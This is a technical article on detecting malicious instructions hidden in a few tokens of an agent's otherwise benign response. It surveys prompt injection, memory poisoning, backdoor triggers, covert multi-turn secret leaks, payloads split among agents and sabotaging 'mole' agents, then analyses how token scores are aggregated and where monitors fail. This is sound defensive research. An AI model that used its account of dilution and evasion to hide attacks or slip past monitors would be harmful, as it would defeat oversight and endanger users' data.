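# Detecting malicious instructions hidden in a few tokens of an otherwise benign LLM response

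## Agents, responses and injected instructions

Large language models (LLMs) produce text that people read, software executes and other models take as input. An attacker who gains influence over a model can make it insert a short instruction or command that serves the attacker into a response that is otherwise useful and correct. Detecting such responses is a young problem in AI security. A method that judges the response as a whole can miss the few harmful words, but flagging every odd word raises too many false alarms to handle.

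### Tokens, agents and multi-agent systems

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token is roughly three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A model's response is the text it generates at one step, including the text of any tool call.

An agent is an LLM that acts in steps, calling tools and exchanging messages. *AttriGuard* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, describes one formally as a policy $\pi$, which the LLM implements, together with a set of tools such as a web browser or an email client. At step $t$ the model works from a context

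$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

which holds the user's task $T_u$, the agent's earlier actions $A$ and everything the tools have returned, $O$. From this context the model samples its next action, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. If the output contains a tool call, the surrounding software executes it, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. If it contains none, the run stops with an answer or a question to the user.

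The context is a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a tool's result begin, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart. A sentence in a web page can therefore affect the model much as a sentence from the user does. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will read it and follow it as an instruction.

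A multi-agent system consists of several agents that work on one task and read one another's responses. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, draw the boundary by interaction. Two participants that run on the same LLM count as a multi-agent system if their outputs can affect each other; a single agent that consults several models internally does not. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, write the link between agents as

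$$R_i = \mathrm{LLM}(Q \cup \{R_j : e_{i,j} \in E\}),$$

where $Q$ is the user's query, $E$ the set of communication links, and $R_j$ the response of any agent $j$ that sends messages to agent $i$. One agent's response is part of the next agent's input.

In the running example, which is invented, a research agent searches the web and writes up what it finds. A second agent, with access to the user's files and email, turns the findings into a report and sends it out. The research agent gives a helpful answer of 500 tokens (about 375 words), but ten consecutive tokens (seven or eight words) contain an instruction for the second agent to forward a private file to an outsider. These ten tokens, called the malicious span, make up 2% of the response, and the other 490 are accurate and on topic.

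### How an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one whose prompt, memory, tools or weights an attacker has altered so that it serves the attacker. The simplest route is through the prompt, where the attacker changes the system prompt or enters an overriding instruction in place of the user's request. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this on a six-agent system that analyses financial filings. The study ran 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the rate for whichever model did worst. Instructions entered through the user's input made an agent act outside its permitted scope in 16 to 22% of attempts. All three models date from 2024, so these figures are more useful for comparing routes of attack than for estimating the risk with current models.

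Anyone who can edit a web page, send an email or post a review can control part of what a tool returns. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) classes tool results as untrusted for this reason, whereas system and user prompts are generally trusted. In the same six-agent system, instructions inside retrieved documents succeeded in 48% of attempts. Paul and Nandy also placed instructions in the descriptions that agents use to choose a tool, which succeeded in 42% of attempts.

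A compromise can outlast the session if it reaches the long-term memory that many agents keep and consult in later sessions. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who cannot access this memory directly and can only plant text where the agent will read it. The planted text may contain an explicit request to remember something, or may simply look like the kind of fact that the system prompt instructs the agent to save. It may also survive when the agent summarizes a long session, or enter a reusable procedure that the agent writes after finishing a task. A single successful write is enough, because the agent later retrieves the entry as its own trusted knowledge. On two agent systems, the attacks succeeded on average in about half of the attempts.

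An attacker who tampers with the training data can install a backdoor in a model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a certain trigger appears in the input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if a particular two-word phrase precedes the question. The phrase is the trigger for the false agreement, which is called the payload. In an agent, the payload can be an action. The agent in *SilentCall* (2026) behaves normally until the system date reads 2026, then makes an extra tool call that sends out credentials.

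Such backdoors need little poisoned material. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, used 250 malicious documents to install simple, low-stakes backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Backdoors can also survive later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for a 4-billion-parameter agent. After later training, the agent still carried out the payload at least once in 32 tries in 92.7% of cases when the trigger was an ordinary string, and in 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to inject. The payload did not appear on clean prompts.

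The attack route determines what a defender can see beforehand. Instructions injected through a prompt or a tool result appear in the agent's input, where a filter might catch them. A poisoned memory entry may read like an ordinary fact. A backdoor that responds to the date involves no suspicious input at all, and *SilentCall* notes that cleaning the input cannot remove the cue unless the defender already knows it. But if the attack works through what the agent writes, the result appears in the response whichever route the attacker took, which is the main reason to inspect responses as well as inputs.

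### Where a hidden instruction takes effect

The malicious span has no effect until a person or program acts on it, and in the running example the first to do so is another agent. Paul and Nandy also tested this case and found that instructions a compromised agent embedded in its output pushed the receiving agent outside its scope in up to 36% of attempts. Such messages travel only between the system's parts, so they never pass through the filters at its edge. If the receiving model has a backdoor, a trigger phrase in the message could be enough, even if it isn't worded as an instruction.

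A user can also be the target. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu et al., 2025) describes a web page on which an attacker has left a comment written for AI search tools. When the model summarises the page, its summary sends readers to the attacker's site. The harmful part of the response is a web address and a recommendation, which would look normal in many legitimate summaries.

Software may also execute all or part of the response. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes an attack on the chatbot DeepSeek in which the model's answer contained web code that ran in the user's browser and could read the user's login data. Tool calls often have to pass a check before they take effect. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with requests whose proof of authorisation was invalid. Two models asked for the protected action in 52.1%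 and 54.2% of trials, but a fixed rule at the tool blocked all of these requests. The same rule did accept a false claim when a compromised signer had supplied a valid proof. Such a check reduces the damage from hidden tool calls when the attacker lacks authority, but it does not protect a user who reads a misleading sentence.

In the running example, the attack passes through two of these places. The second agent reads the ten tokens and calls its email tool, which sends the file. Each message and call can look valid on its own, so Yang and colleagues argue for tracing an attack from its entry to its consequence.

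### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives a piece of text a score and compares it with a threshold. The table lists the terms that describe how well a detector works, illustrated with invented figures.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detector score | A number that says how suspicious an item is | The research agent's response scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Threshold | The score at which the detector starts to flag items | With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags that response |
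| False positive rate | The share of benign items that the detector flags | 10 flags among 1,000 benign responses make 1% |
| False negative rate | The share of malicious items that the detector misses | 30 misses among 100 malicious responses make 30% |
| AUROC | The probability that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one | Malicious scores of 0.5 and 0.9 against benign scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 win 5 of 6 pairs, or about 0.83 |

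An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a system in use has to pick one. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Many studies therefore report the detection rate (100% minus the false negative rate) at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 1%.

Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on tool outputs in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, and the results show how much this choice matters. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score, 1.00, to a harmless message confirming a password change. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of the benign outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Because a task usually involves several tool calls, those false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate,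 PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the injected outputs.

### Input text and response text

Liu tested text on its way into an agent. Much of the other evidence on detectors also comes from prompts, documents or tool outputs, and these detectors may not have been tested on what an agent writes. There is still a good argument that they are relevant. *ARGUS* (2026) lists tool results, retrieved documents, memory and messages from other agents together as content that can shape an agent's later decisions. For the second agent in the running example, the research agent's answer is also incoming text, so a detector could screen it as it would screen a web page.

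The available results give reason for caution about whether the detector would still work. At the same false positive rate, PIGuard caught 2.1% of injections in AgentDojo and 95.1% in BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attack strings into emails, tables and code. Liu attributes the gap to the form of PIGuard's training texts, which included more than a thousand complete BIPIA inputs. PIGuard had also seen most of the attack strings in another collection as short prompts, but inside tool outputs it detected them no more often than strings it had never seen. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) wrapped prompts in a data format, padded them with other text or put an official-looking prefix before them, and found that these changes mainly made detectors flag more benign items.

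Many tool outputs are lists and records, while an agent's response is mostly prose. An instruction is also out of place in a calendar entry but normal in a response, because agents often instruct each other. An honest research agent might end its response by asking the next agent to send the report to a client, and a detector that has learned to flag instructions would flag this too. A method that works on inputs is therefore worth trying on responses, but it still has to be tested there.

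### Three detection tasks

Flagging a response means deciding whether it contains anything malicious. For the running example, the correct output is a single "yes". A system can use that output to withhold the response, but the user then loses 490 benign tokens along with the ten malicious ones.

Localising the span means identifying which tokens are malicious. Jia and colleagues define the task for contaminated input data. A method receives the text and returns the part it classifies as injected, and the evaluation measures how closely this matches the true injection. A defender can then remove that part and use the rest, or trace who put it there. In their experiments, splitting a text into pieces and running an ordinary detector on each worked poorly because such detectors learn to classify whole texts. Most methods in later sections instead start from token scores, which measure how suspicious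 each token is, and need a further rule to turn these scores into a verdict on the response. A detector can correctly flag a malicious response but fail to locate the malicious tokens. For example, it might flag the research agent's answer because of an unusual company name, which counts as a correct flag but points to the wrong words.

To identify the compromised agent from which an attack comes, Pan and colleagues compute an anomaly score for each agent from the responses and communication links, and cut off agents with high scores. They use separate token scores to explain the decision. The agent that wrote the malicious span may only have passed on what another agent sent, so *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces harmful content back through earlier messages, memory entries and tool results until it reaches a state with no harmful predecessor. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized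 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes related work, beginning with the Who&When benchmark, on finding which agent caused a failure and at which step. *CASPIAN* (2026), a method for monitoring attacks that spread between agents, uses memory, tool use and execution as well as messages. Its tests indicate that a monitor restricted to messages can miss part of the spread.

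## Why the malicious part is usually short, and when it is not

In the running example, the attack takes up ten of the 500 tokens. If attackers could just as easily spread it over the whole response, scoring individual tokens would be little better than judging the response as a whole. There are good reasons to expect short spans in many attacks, but few measurements exist, and most are of input text rather than responses.

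### What keeps the span short

An instruction needs little more than an imperative and a target. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) gives the example of an email that asks its human reader to post some documents and make a payment. Near the end is an instruction for an email assistant to summarise the bank statements in the inbox and send them to an outside address. It takes up 23 of the email's 72 words. The first nine are only a notice that something important follows, and the other 14, including one for the address, are the command.

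Attackers often add text to make the model more likely to comply. *PISanitizer* (2025), a defence for models that read long documents, treats the injected text as a separator followed by the instruction. Some attackers also append a suffix whose tokens are optimised to make the output they want likely. These additions make the malicious part longer, though they may also make it easier to spot. A message from a compromised agent to another agent may need neither a separator nor a suffix, since the receiving agent is already set up to receive instructions from it.

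The rest of the response has to stay useful, or someone will notice the agent. If the research agent sent only the instruction about the private file, the second agent would have no findings to report. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants planted instructions in material that agents would read. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final response with no clue to it. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). In these attacks the harm lay in the agent's actions, so a detector that read only the final response would have had little to find.

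Another reason for an attacker to keep a trigger phrase short is that a short phrase fits easily into an ordinary sentence, as with the two-word trigger for false agreement described earlier. The phrase should also be rare, because a common one would set off the payload for users unconnected to the attack, who might report it. But rarity can make a trigger less reliable, as it did in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

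The shortest spans occur in tool calls. Suppose the second agent in the running example has a legitimate reason to email the private file to the user's accountant. The harmful call would then differ from the proper one only in the recipient's address. The attacker's address may look ordinary, so a detector has to know who the recipient should be.

### What the datasets measure

Pan and colleagues claim that malicious behaviour is often "camouflaged within a small fraction of tokens", so their detector, XG-Guard, uses token scores as well as whole-response scores. They do not report what fraction of tokens in their test responses was malicious. They cite a study of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces without an attacker, for the related claim that a few tokens often account for malicious output. In three of their six test settings, the attacker altered an agent's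 system prompt to make the group do worse on knowledge or arithmetic questions. An agent with such a prompt may argue for a wrong answer throughout its response.

Collections of prompt injections could in principle show how long the malicious part usually is, but many do not label where an injection begins and ends. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) merged 20 public datasets whose labels instead range from a simple malicious-or-benign mark to the attack's category, intent or success. *AgentDrift* (2026) is more precise because it labels each of the 71,024 steps in 12,536 synthetic agent runs. These labels identify the steps that an injection affected, but a step can contain many benign tokens.

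When the length of an injection is known, the dataset's designers may have chosen it. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which presents a monitor for prompt injection, used an LLM to generate attacks on long documents and instructed it to keep each one "ideally under 30 tokens". *MINE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 694 contexts that average 4,032 words, each expanded from a shorter text so that researchers can measure how length alone affects a defence. A 30-token injection (about 22 words) would make up roughly half a percent of a context that size. Finding such a small injection is a realistic challenge for a detector, but its length is not evidence of what attackers choose to write.

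Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report much higher fractions in *From Judgment to Interference*, the largest count for responses. Their dataset contains 12,677 harmful responses to harmful prompts, averaging about 416 words. They label 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words as harmful. For another 160 harmful responses to harmless prompts, the figures are 40.0% and 27.1%. The harmful words are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end.

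These word counts are approximate because an LLM marked the harmful sentences and a rule then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. Li and colleagues had already tried comparing word probabilities between an aligned and an uncensored model, and asking a strong LLM to pick out the harmful words, but neither method gave reasonable labels when they checked the results by hand. More importantly, most of these responses answer a harmful request openly, so there was no reason to keep the harmful part small. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how much harmful text a compromised agent would write if it were trying to hide.

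The evidence that malicious spans in agents' responses are short is therefore mainly examples and the reasons given above. These reasons apply best when the attacker wants one specific action. An attacker who only wants the group to do worse has other options.

### Harm spread over ordinary contributions

An agent can spend a whole response arguing for a wrong or inferior answer. If the research agent recommended the worse of two suppliers, all 500 tokens could be reasonable-looking arguments for it. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that hide their intention this way while staying fluent and in their assigned role. Some argued over several turns for a defensible but inferior solution, some gradually moved the discussion to a different problem, some presented false claims as accepted knowledge, and some slowed the work with needless detail and repeated checks.

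In the experiments, one such agent joined a group of GPT-4o-mini agents, which answered 100 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows results for groups in which all agents had equal authority. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

| Hidden strategy | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious agent | 85% | 84% |
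| Arguing for an inferior answer | 73% | 74% |
| Changing the problem | 79% | 51% |
| Presenting false claims as accepted | 76% | 55% |
| Delaying the work | 83% | 77% |

The delaying agent had little effect on MMLU accuracy but raised the group's token use per question from about 6,500 to 10,900. False claims can still be short. In one case the agent recommended a nonexistent software library, and the harmful part was little more than the library's name.

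Xie and colleagues also built a detector that infers a personality profile for each agent, watches for changes and then questions the agent. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of malicious agents caught. On MMLU conversations, the detector scored about 65 to 81% against the four hidden strategies. It scored above 89% against two openly malicious kinds of agent in groups with a central coordinator. Delaying agents were the hardest to find, and the detector missed 36 to 44% of them. Because it judges behaviour over a conversation, we can't tell from these results how well token scores would do. But a delaying agent can write only correct and relevant sentences, in which case no run of tokens is an obvious candidate for the malicious span.

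### Secrets leaked over several turns

An agent could leak a password to an attacker one character per turn, in responses that each look harmless. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested this with 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations, each containing four to eight attempts to leak part of a secret.

Their monitor gives each turn a leakage score and adds the scores up over the conversation. A trained model rates how well the response fits the real secret ($a_0$) and how well it fits each of 16 alternatives ($a_1$ to $a_{16}$). The score for turn $t$, in bits, is

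$$\hat I_t = \log_2 17 + \log_2 \frac{e^{a_0}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{16} e^{a_j}}.$$

If the response fits all 17 secrets equally well, the fraction is 1/17 and the score is zero. If it fits only the real one, the fraction approaches 1 and the score approaches its maximum of about 4.09. The monitor blocks the response once the total reaches 10, so a leak must span at least three turns to be blocked.

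This monitor caught 90% of the attacks. Of the detectors that checked each turn separately, a search for the secret itself caught none, a check for planted fake credentials caught 6%, and the safety classifier Llama Guard caught 12%. Chauhan and Revankar call the results preliminary because they built the small test themselves. The missed attacks came early in conversations that ended before the total was high enough to trigger detection, and an attacker could also reset the total by starting a new session. The monitor did not check the arguments of tool calls, where agents often use credentials.

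### A payload divided among agents

Attackers can also divide the malicious content between several agents, so that no agent holds all of it. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a manager assigns work to three other agents. Some of these agents' tools return a genuine result with an encrypted fragment of a program attached. The agents continue their task, and after the run a component outside the system collects the fragments and executes the program. In this study, the malicious text is in the tool results the agents read, not in the responses they write.

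The study used five open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters and two sets of tools, one for searching a database and one for looking up weather, news and places. Of 2,082 runs, 981 contained at least one fragment, and the attack succeeded in 428 of these. Success rates ranged from 14.5% to 72.1% depending on the model.

The main detector is a classifier that uses simple statistics of the run so far, such as how random the text looks. It flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, a median of twelve steps before the end of the run. The program executes only after the agents finish, so this would leave time to stop it. The detector hardly ever raised an alarm before the first fragment appeared. Its false positive rate was 1.1% on runs without fragments but 27.6% on all runs without a successful attack, because it also flagged many runs in which fragments were present but the program never executed.

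Encrypted text looks very different from a weather report, so Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested how much the detector depended on this difference. They rewrote the fragments as ordinary English words and retrained the detectors. They also removed the length of tool results from the detectors' statistics, because the rewritten fragments still made the affected results about a third longer. For comparison, they tested a simpler detector that saw only the current tool result. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each version caught at a false positive rate of about 1% on runs without fragments.

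| What the detector reads | Length included? | Encrypted fragments | Fragments as ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run so far | Yes | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| The run so far | No | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| Current tool result only | Yes | 100% | 77.8% |
| Current tool result only | No | 93.7% | 30.4% |

With encrypted fragments, a detector given one tool result does about as well as one given everything so far. No single result contains the whole program, but one fragment is enough to show that something is wrong. Earlier steps help only when both cues are gone, and not with all tools. In that case, including them improved detection for all five models with the database tools but worsened it for four of the five with the other set.

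Removing the cues also delays the alarm. At a more permissive threshold, the detector that reads the run so far still caught 98.6% of attacks without either cue, but the median first alarm moved from step 7 to step 12. It flagged only 22.3% of attacks before the last fragment arrived. Removing length also made the detector fail on unfamiliar tools. After training on the weather, news and places tools, its F1 score on the database tools was 83% with length and 3% without it.

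In the same study, three anomaly detectors trained only on clean runs used statistics averaged over each whole run, and none reached an AUROC of 0.7. Fernandez Arias and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging, which dilutes the signal from fragments that affect only one or two steps.

These results cover one kind of attack. The ordinary-word fragments are also somewhat artificial, because the researchers inserted them into the records of finished runs, so the agents never had to read them.

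### When token scores can work

Token-level detection can work only if some token or short span looks different from what a benign agent would have written in the same context. A payload split into fragments can still be detected if the fragments stand out, which is why the detector limited to one tool result did so well on encrypted text. A long argument for a wrong answer may also contain a revealing phrase, such as the name of the nonexistent library.

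What counts as different depends on the information available to the detector. In the email from *CommandSans*, it has to recognise whom each instruction is for, because Das and colleagues mark only those meant for the assistant. To recognise the attacker's address in a tool call, it needs access to the user's request or contact list.

An agent that delays the group's work by writing correct, relevant sentences may never meet the condition, however long the conversation gets. A defender would have to look at the agent's behaviour over many turns, or the cost and quality of the group's work.

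## Combining token scores into one verdict

Suppose a detector has scored every token in a response, and malicious tokens tend to score higher than benign ones. An aggregation rule combines these scores into one score for the whole response. With the same token scores, one rule can catch nearly every attack while another misses most of them.

### Dilution in an average

The simplest rule is the mean. Let the benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let malicious tokens score $\mu$ higher on average with the same spread. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are malicious, the expected mean score rises from 0 to $k\mu/n$. The mean of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

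$$\frac{k\mu/n}{1/\sqrt n}=\frac{k\mu}{\sqrt n}.$$

In this formula, extra benign text dilutes the signal by increasing $\sqrt n$ while leaving $k\mu$ unchanged, so an attacker can halve the ratio by making the response four times as long. Unless $\mu$ is large, the mean works only if the number of malicious tokens is well above $\sqrt n$. For a response of 500 tokens, $\sqrt n$ is about 22, more than twice the length of the span in the running example.

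A detector that classifies a single embedding of the whole response has the same weakness. Many embedding models use mean pooling, which averages the token vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$ into one vector $\bar e$. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ reads that vector, its output is

$$w\cdot\bar e=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w\cdot e_i,$$

which is just the mean of $n$ token scores. A more complicated classifier still receives only the average, in which the ten malicious tokens have a combined weight of 2%. To see how little this changes the embedding, divide the response into 50 pieces of ten tokens. Suppose the 49 benign pieces share one vector and the malicious piece has a perpendicular vector of the same length. The cosine similarity between the pooled vector and that of a clean response, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, is then $49/\sqrt{49^2+1}\approx 0.9998$. Two honest answers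 to the same question would normally differ by much more.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, analysed this effect for sentences in long texts. They take $m$ sentence vectors of length 1 and average them. If $C_{\text{pair}}$ is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two sentences, the average distance between a sentence and the pooled vector is

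$$C_{\text{mean}}=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{m-1}{m}\,C_{\text{pair}}}.$$

Pooling therefore loses nothing if all the sentences have the same vector, and it loses more as the vectors become more varied. For ten sentences with an average pairwise distance of 0.5, $C_{\text{mean}}$ is about 0.26.

In real embedding models, each token's vector depends on the surrounding text, so a text's embedding is not an average of separate sentence vectors. Gao and colleagues therefore also encoded groups of ten sentences from scientific abstracts as single texts. The two distances still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88. In a search test, they lengthened each sentence in a collection and checked whether 1,000 query sentences kept their nearest matches. Repeating a sentence up to ten times, which adds length but no new content, had almost no effect. When they added one different sentence instead, only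 about 70% of the nearest matches stayed the same, and fewer did with longer mixtures. None of these texts contained attacks, but an injected instruction also differs from the text around it.

### The running example under four rules

To compare aggregation rules, assume that token scores are independent and normally distributed, with $n=500$, $k=10$ and $\mu=3$. Each rule gets a threshold that flags 1% of benign responses of the same length. Below, $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function.

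**Mean.** Multiplying the mean by $\sqrt n$ gives a standard normal score for benign responses, so the threshold is 2.33. The attack raises the expected score to $10\times3/\sqrt{500}\approx1.34$, so the mean detects it with probability $P(Z>2.33-1.34)$, or about 16%.

The maximum rule flags a response if its highest token score exceeds a threshold $t$. All 500 scores in a benign response must stay below $t$ with probability 0.99, so $\Phi(t)^{500}=0.99$ and $t\approx4.11$. A malicious token's score stays below $t$ with probability $\Phi(4.11-3)\approx0.866$. An attack escapes only if the scores of all ten malicious tokens and all 490 benign tokens stay below $t$. The probability of this is about $0.866^{10}\times0.99\approx0.23$, so the rule catches about 77% of attacks.

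The **top-$m$ mean** averages the $m$ highest scores, wherever they occur. Its detection rate has no equally simple formula, but a normal approximation for $m=10$ gives roughly 95%.

**Best window.** This rule adds up the scores in every run of $w$ consecutive tokens, divides each sum by $\sqrt w$ to restore a standard deviation of 1, and takes the highest result. With $w=10$ there are 491 windows. Allowing each a $0.01/491$ chance of a false alarm sets the threshold at about 4.10, which is slightly stricter than necessary because the windows overlap. The window that matches the malicious span has an expected score of $10\times3/\sqrt{10}\approx9.49$, so the rule misses fewer than one attack in ten million.

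The table also shows what happens if the same ten tokens appear in a response of 5,000 tokens.

| Rule | Caught in 500 tokens | Caught in 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16% | 3% |
| Maximum | 77% | 43% |
| Mean of the ten highest scores | About 95% | About 60% |
| Best ten-token window | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

In the longer response, the expected score for the mean falls to 0.42. The threshold for the maximum rises to 4.61 because the response has more benign tokens that could score high by chance. The threshold for the windows rises by about the same amount but remains far below 9.49.

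Windows work so well because they average the malicious tokens together and leave out most of the benign ones. Donoho and Kipnis (2021), in *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism*, analyse a related case in which weak signals come in groups of $k$. Combining the scores in each group before testing multiplies the shift by $\sqrt k$, so a much weaker signal becomes detectable. Their groups are known in advance, whereas a malicious span can start anywhere. With fixed blocks of ten tokens, the span could fall half in one block and half in the next, and overlapping windows avoid the resulting drop to an expected score of only 4.74 in each block.

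The defender also doesn't know how long the span is. A 50-token window around the ten malicious tokens has an expected score of $30/\sqrt{50}\approx4.24$, barely above its threshold of 4.08. A detector can try window lengths of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. Testing these roughly 4,000 windows raises the threshold to about 4.57, but an eight-token window inside the span has an expected score of 8.49, so the detector would almost never miss the span.

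The mean is better when an attack affects the whole response. If all 500 token scores shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, the mean would catch 98% of attacks and the maximum about 2%. This could happen if the research agent argued for the worse supplier throughout its answer, provided the argument affected the token scores. A detector can use both the mean and the best window, each with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and lose little power against either kind of attack.

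### Higher criticism

Malicious tokens may not be adjacent, and there may be too few to noticeably raise the mean score and none with a high enough score to stand out as the maximum. Higher criticism is a statistical test for such cases. It takes a p-value for each token, the probability that a benign token would score at least as high, and checks whether the response contains more small p-values than expected if every token were benign.

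The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a researcher pleased to find 11 significant results at the 5% level among 250 tests. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey's test used one level, such as 5%. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, search over many levels and keep the largest excess. With the p-values sorted so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest, their statistic is

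$$HC_n^*=\max_{1\le i\le\alpha_0 n}\frac{\sqrt n\,\bigl(i/n-p_{(i)}\bigr)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}.$$

Here $i/n$ is the share of tokens with p-values no greater than $p_{(i)}$, and $p_{(i)}$ is the share expected in benign text. The other factors convert the difference between these shares into standard deviations. The constant $\alpha_0$, often between 0.1 and 0.5, limits the search to the smaller p-values.

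In the running example, a benign response has on average 25 tokens with p-values below 5%, and the attacked response has 33.6. This excess of 1.8 standard deviations would be easy to miss. At the 0.2% level, the averages are 1 and 6.5, an excess of 5.5 standard deviations. The test automatically selects the level with the largest excess in standard deviations, so the defender doesn't need to know how many tokens are malicious or how far their scores shift.

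Donoho and Jin studied how weak and rare a signal can become before detection is impossible. Their sparse-mixture model compares two hypotheses about the scores:

$$H_0: x_i\sim N(0,1),\qquad H_1: x_i\sim(1-\varepsilon)N(0,1)+\varepsilon N(\mu,1).$$

In the second, each token is malicious with probability $\varepsilon$. The model ties rarity and strength to the length of the text through two constants, $\beta$ and $r$:

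$$\varepsilon=n^{-\beta},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{2r\log n},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1,\quad 0<r<1.$$

A higher $\beta$ means fewer malicious tokens, and a higher $r$ means a larger shift. The highest score among $n$ benign tokens is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm, so a typical malicious token scores lower than the highest benign one when $r$ is below 1.

The detection boundary is the value of $r$ that separates possible from impossible detection as $n$ grows:

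$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt](1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

Below the boundary, no test beats guessing in the limit. Above it, both error rates of higher criticism can approach zero. The maximum has the boundary $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ for every $\beta$, so it is as good as higher criticism for $\beta\ge3/4$, where malicious tokens are very rare, and worse for $\beta<3/4$. The gap is widest near $\beta=1/2$, where the maximum works only if $r$ is above 0.086, while higher criticism works for any positive $r$. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails throughout the model because, like the mean, it can't detect a signal in fewer than about $\sqrt n$ tokens.

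For the running example, $\varepsilon=10/500$ gives $\beta=\log 50/\log 500\approx0.63$, and $\mu=3$ gives $r=9/(2\log 500)\approx0.72$. At this $\beta$, the optimal boundary, which higher criticism attains, is 0.13 and the boundary for the maximum is 0.15, so the example is far above both. These boundaries correspond to shifts of about 1.27 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.38 for the maximum. For such a short span, the theory gives little reason to prefer higher criticism over the maximum.

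These boundaries are also a poor guide to error rates in a text of realistic length. In the 5,000-token version, $\beta\approx0.73$ and $r\approx0.53$. This $r$ is well above the boundary of 0.23 for both tests, yet the maximum misses more than half of the attacks. Donoho and Jin give a more extreme example close to the boundary, with $\beta=0.5$ and $r=0.05$. Even with ten billion observations, the expected excess at the most informative level (2.29) is below their approximate threshold (2.50).

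Higher criticism also needs a high threshold when the false positive rate must be low, because in benign text the smallest p-value alone pushes the statistic above a large value $t$ with a probability of about $1/t^2$. For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold must be at least about 10. In a 500-token response, a single token reaches this level if its p-value is about 0.00002, which is almost exactly the cut-off for a test that uses only the maximum token score. Donoho and Jin recommend a variant, $HC_n^+$, that measures the excess only at p-values above $1/n$. Tokens with smaller p-values still count towards the excess but can't trigger the alarm alone.

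### Finding edited sentences in AI-generated text

Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, used higher criticism to find a few human sentences in articles by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They scored sentences instead of tokens. They used a second language model, GPT-2 or Phi-2, to measure how improbable each sentence was, then compared the result with those for AI-written sentences of the same length to get a p-value. If the test flagged an article, they marked as suspected edits the sentences with p-values up to the level where the excess of small p-values was greatest.

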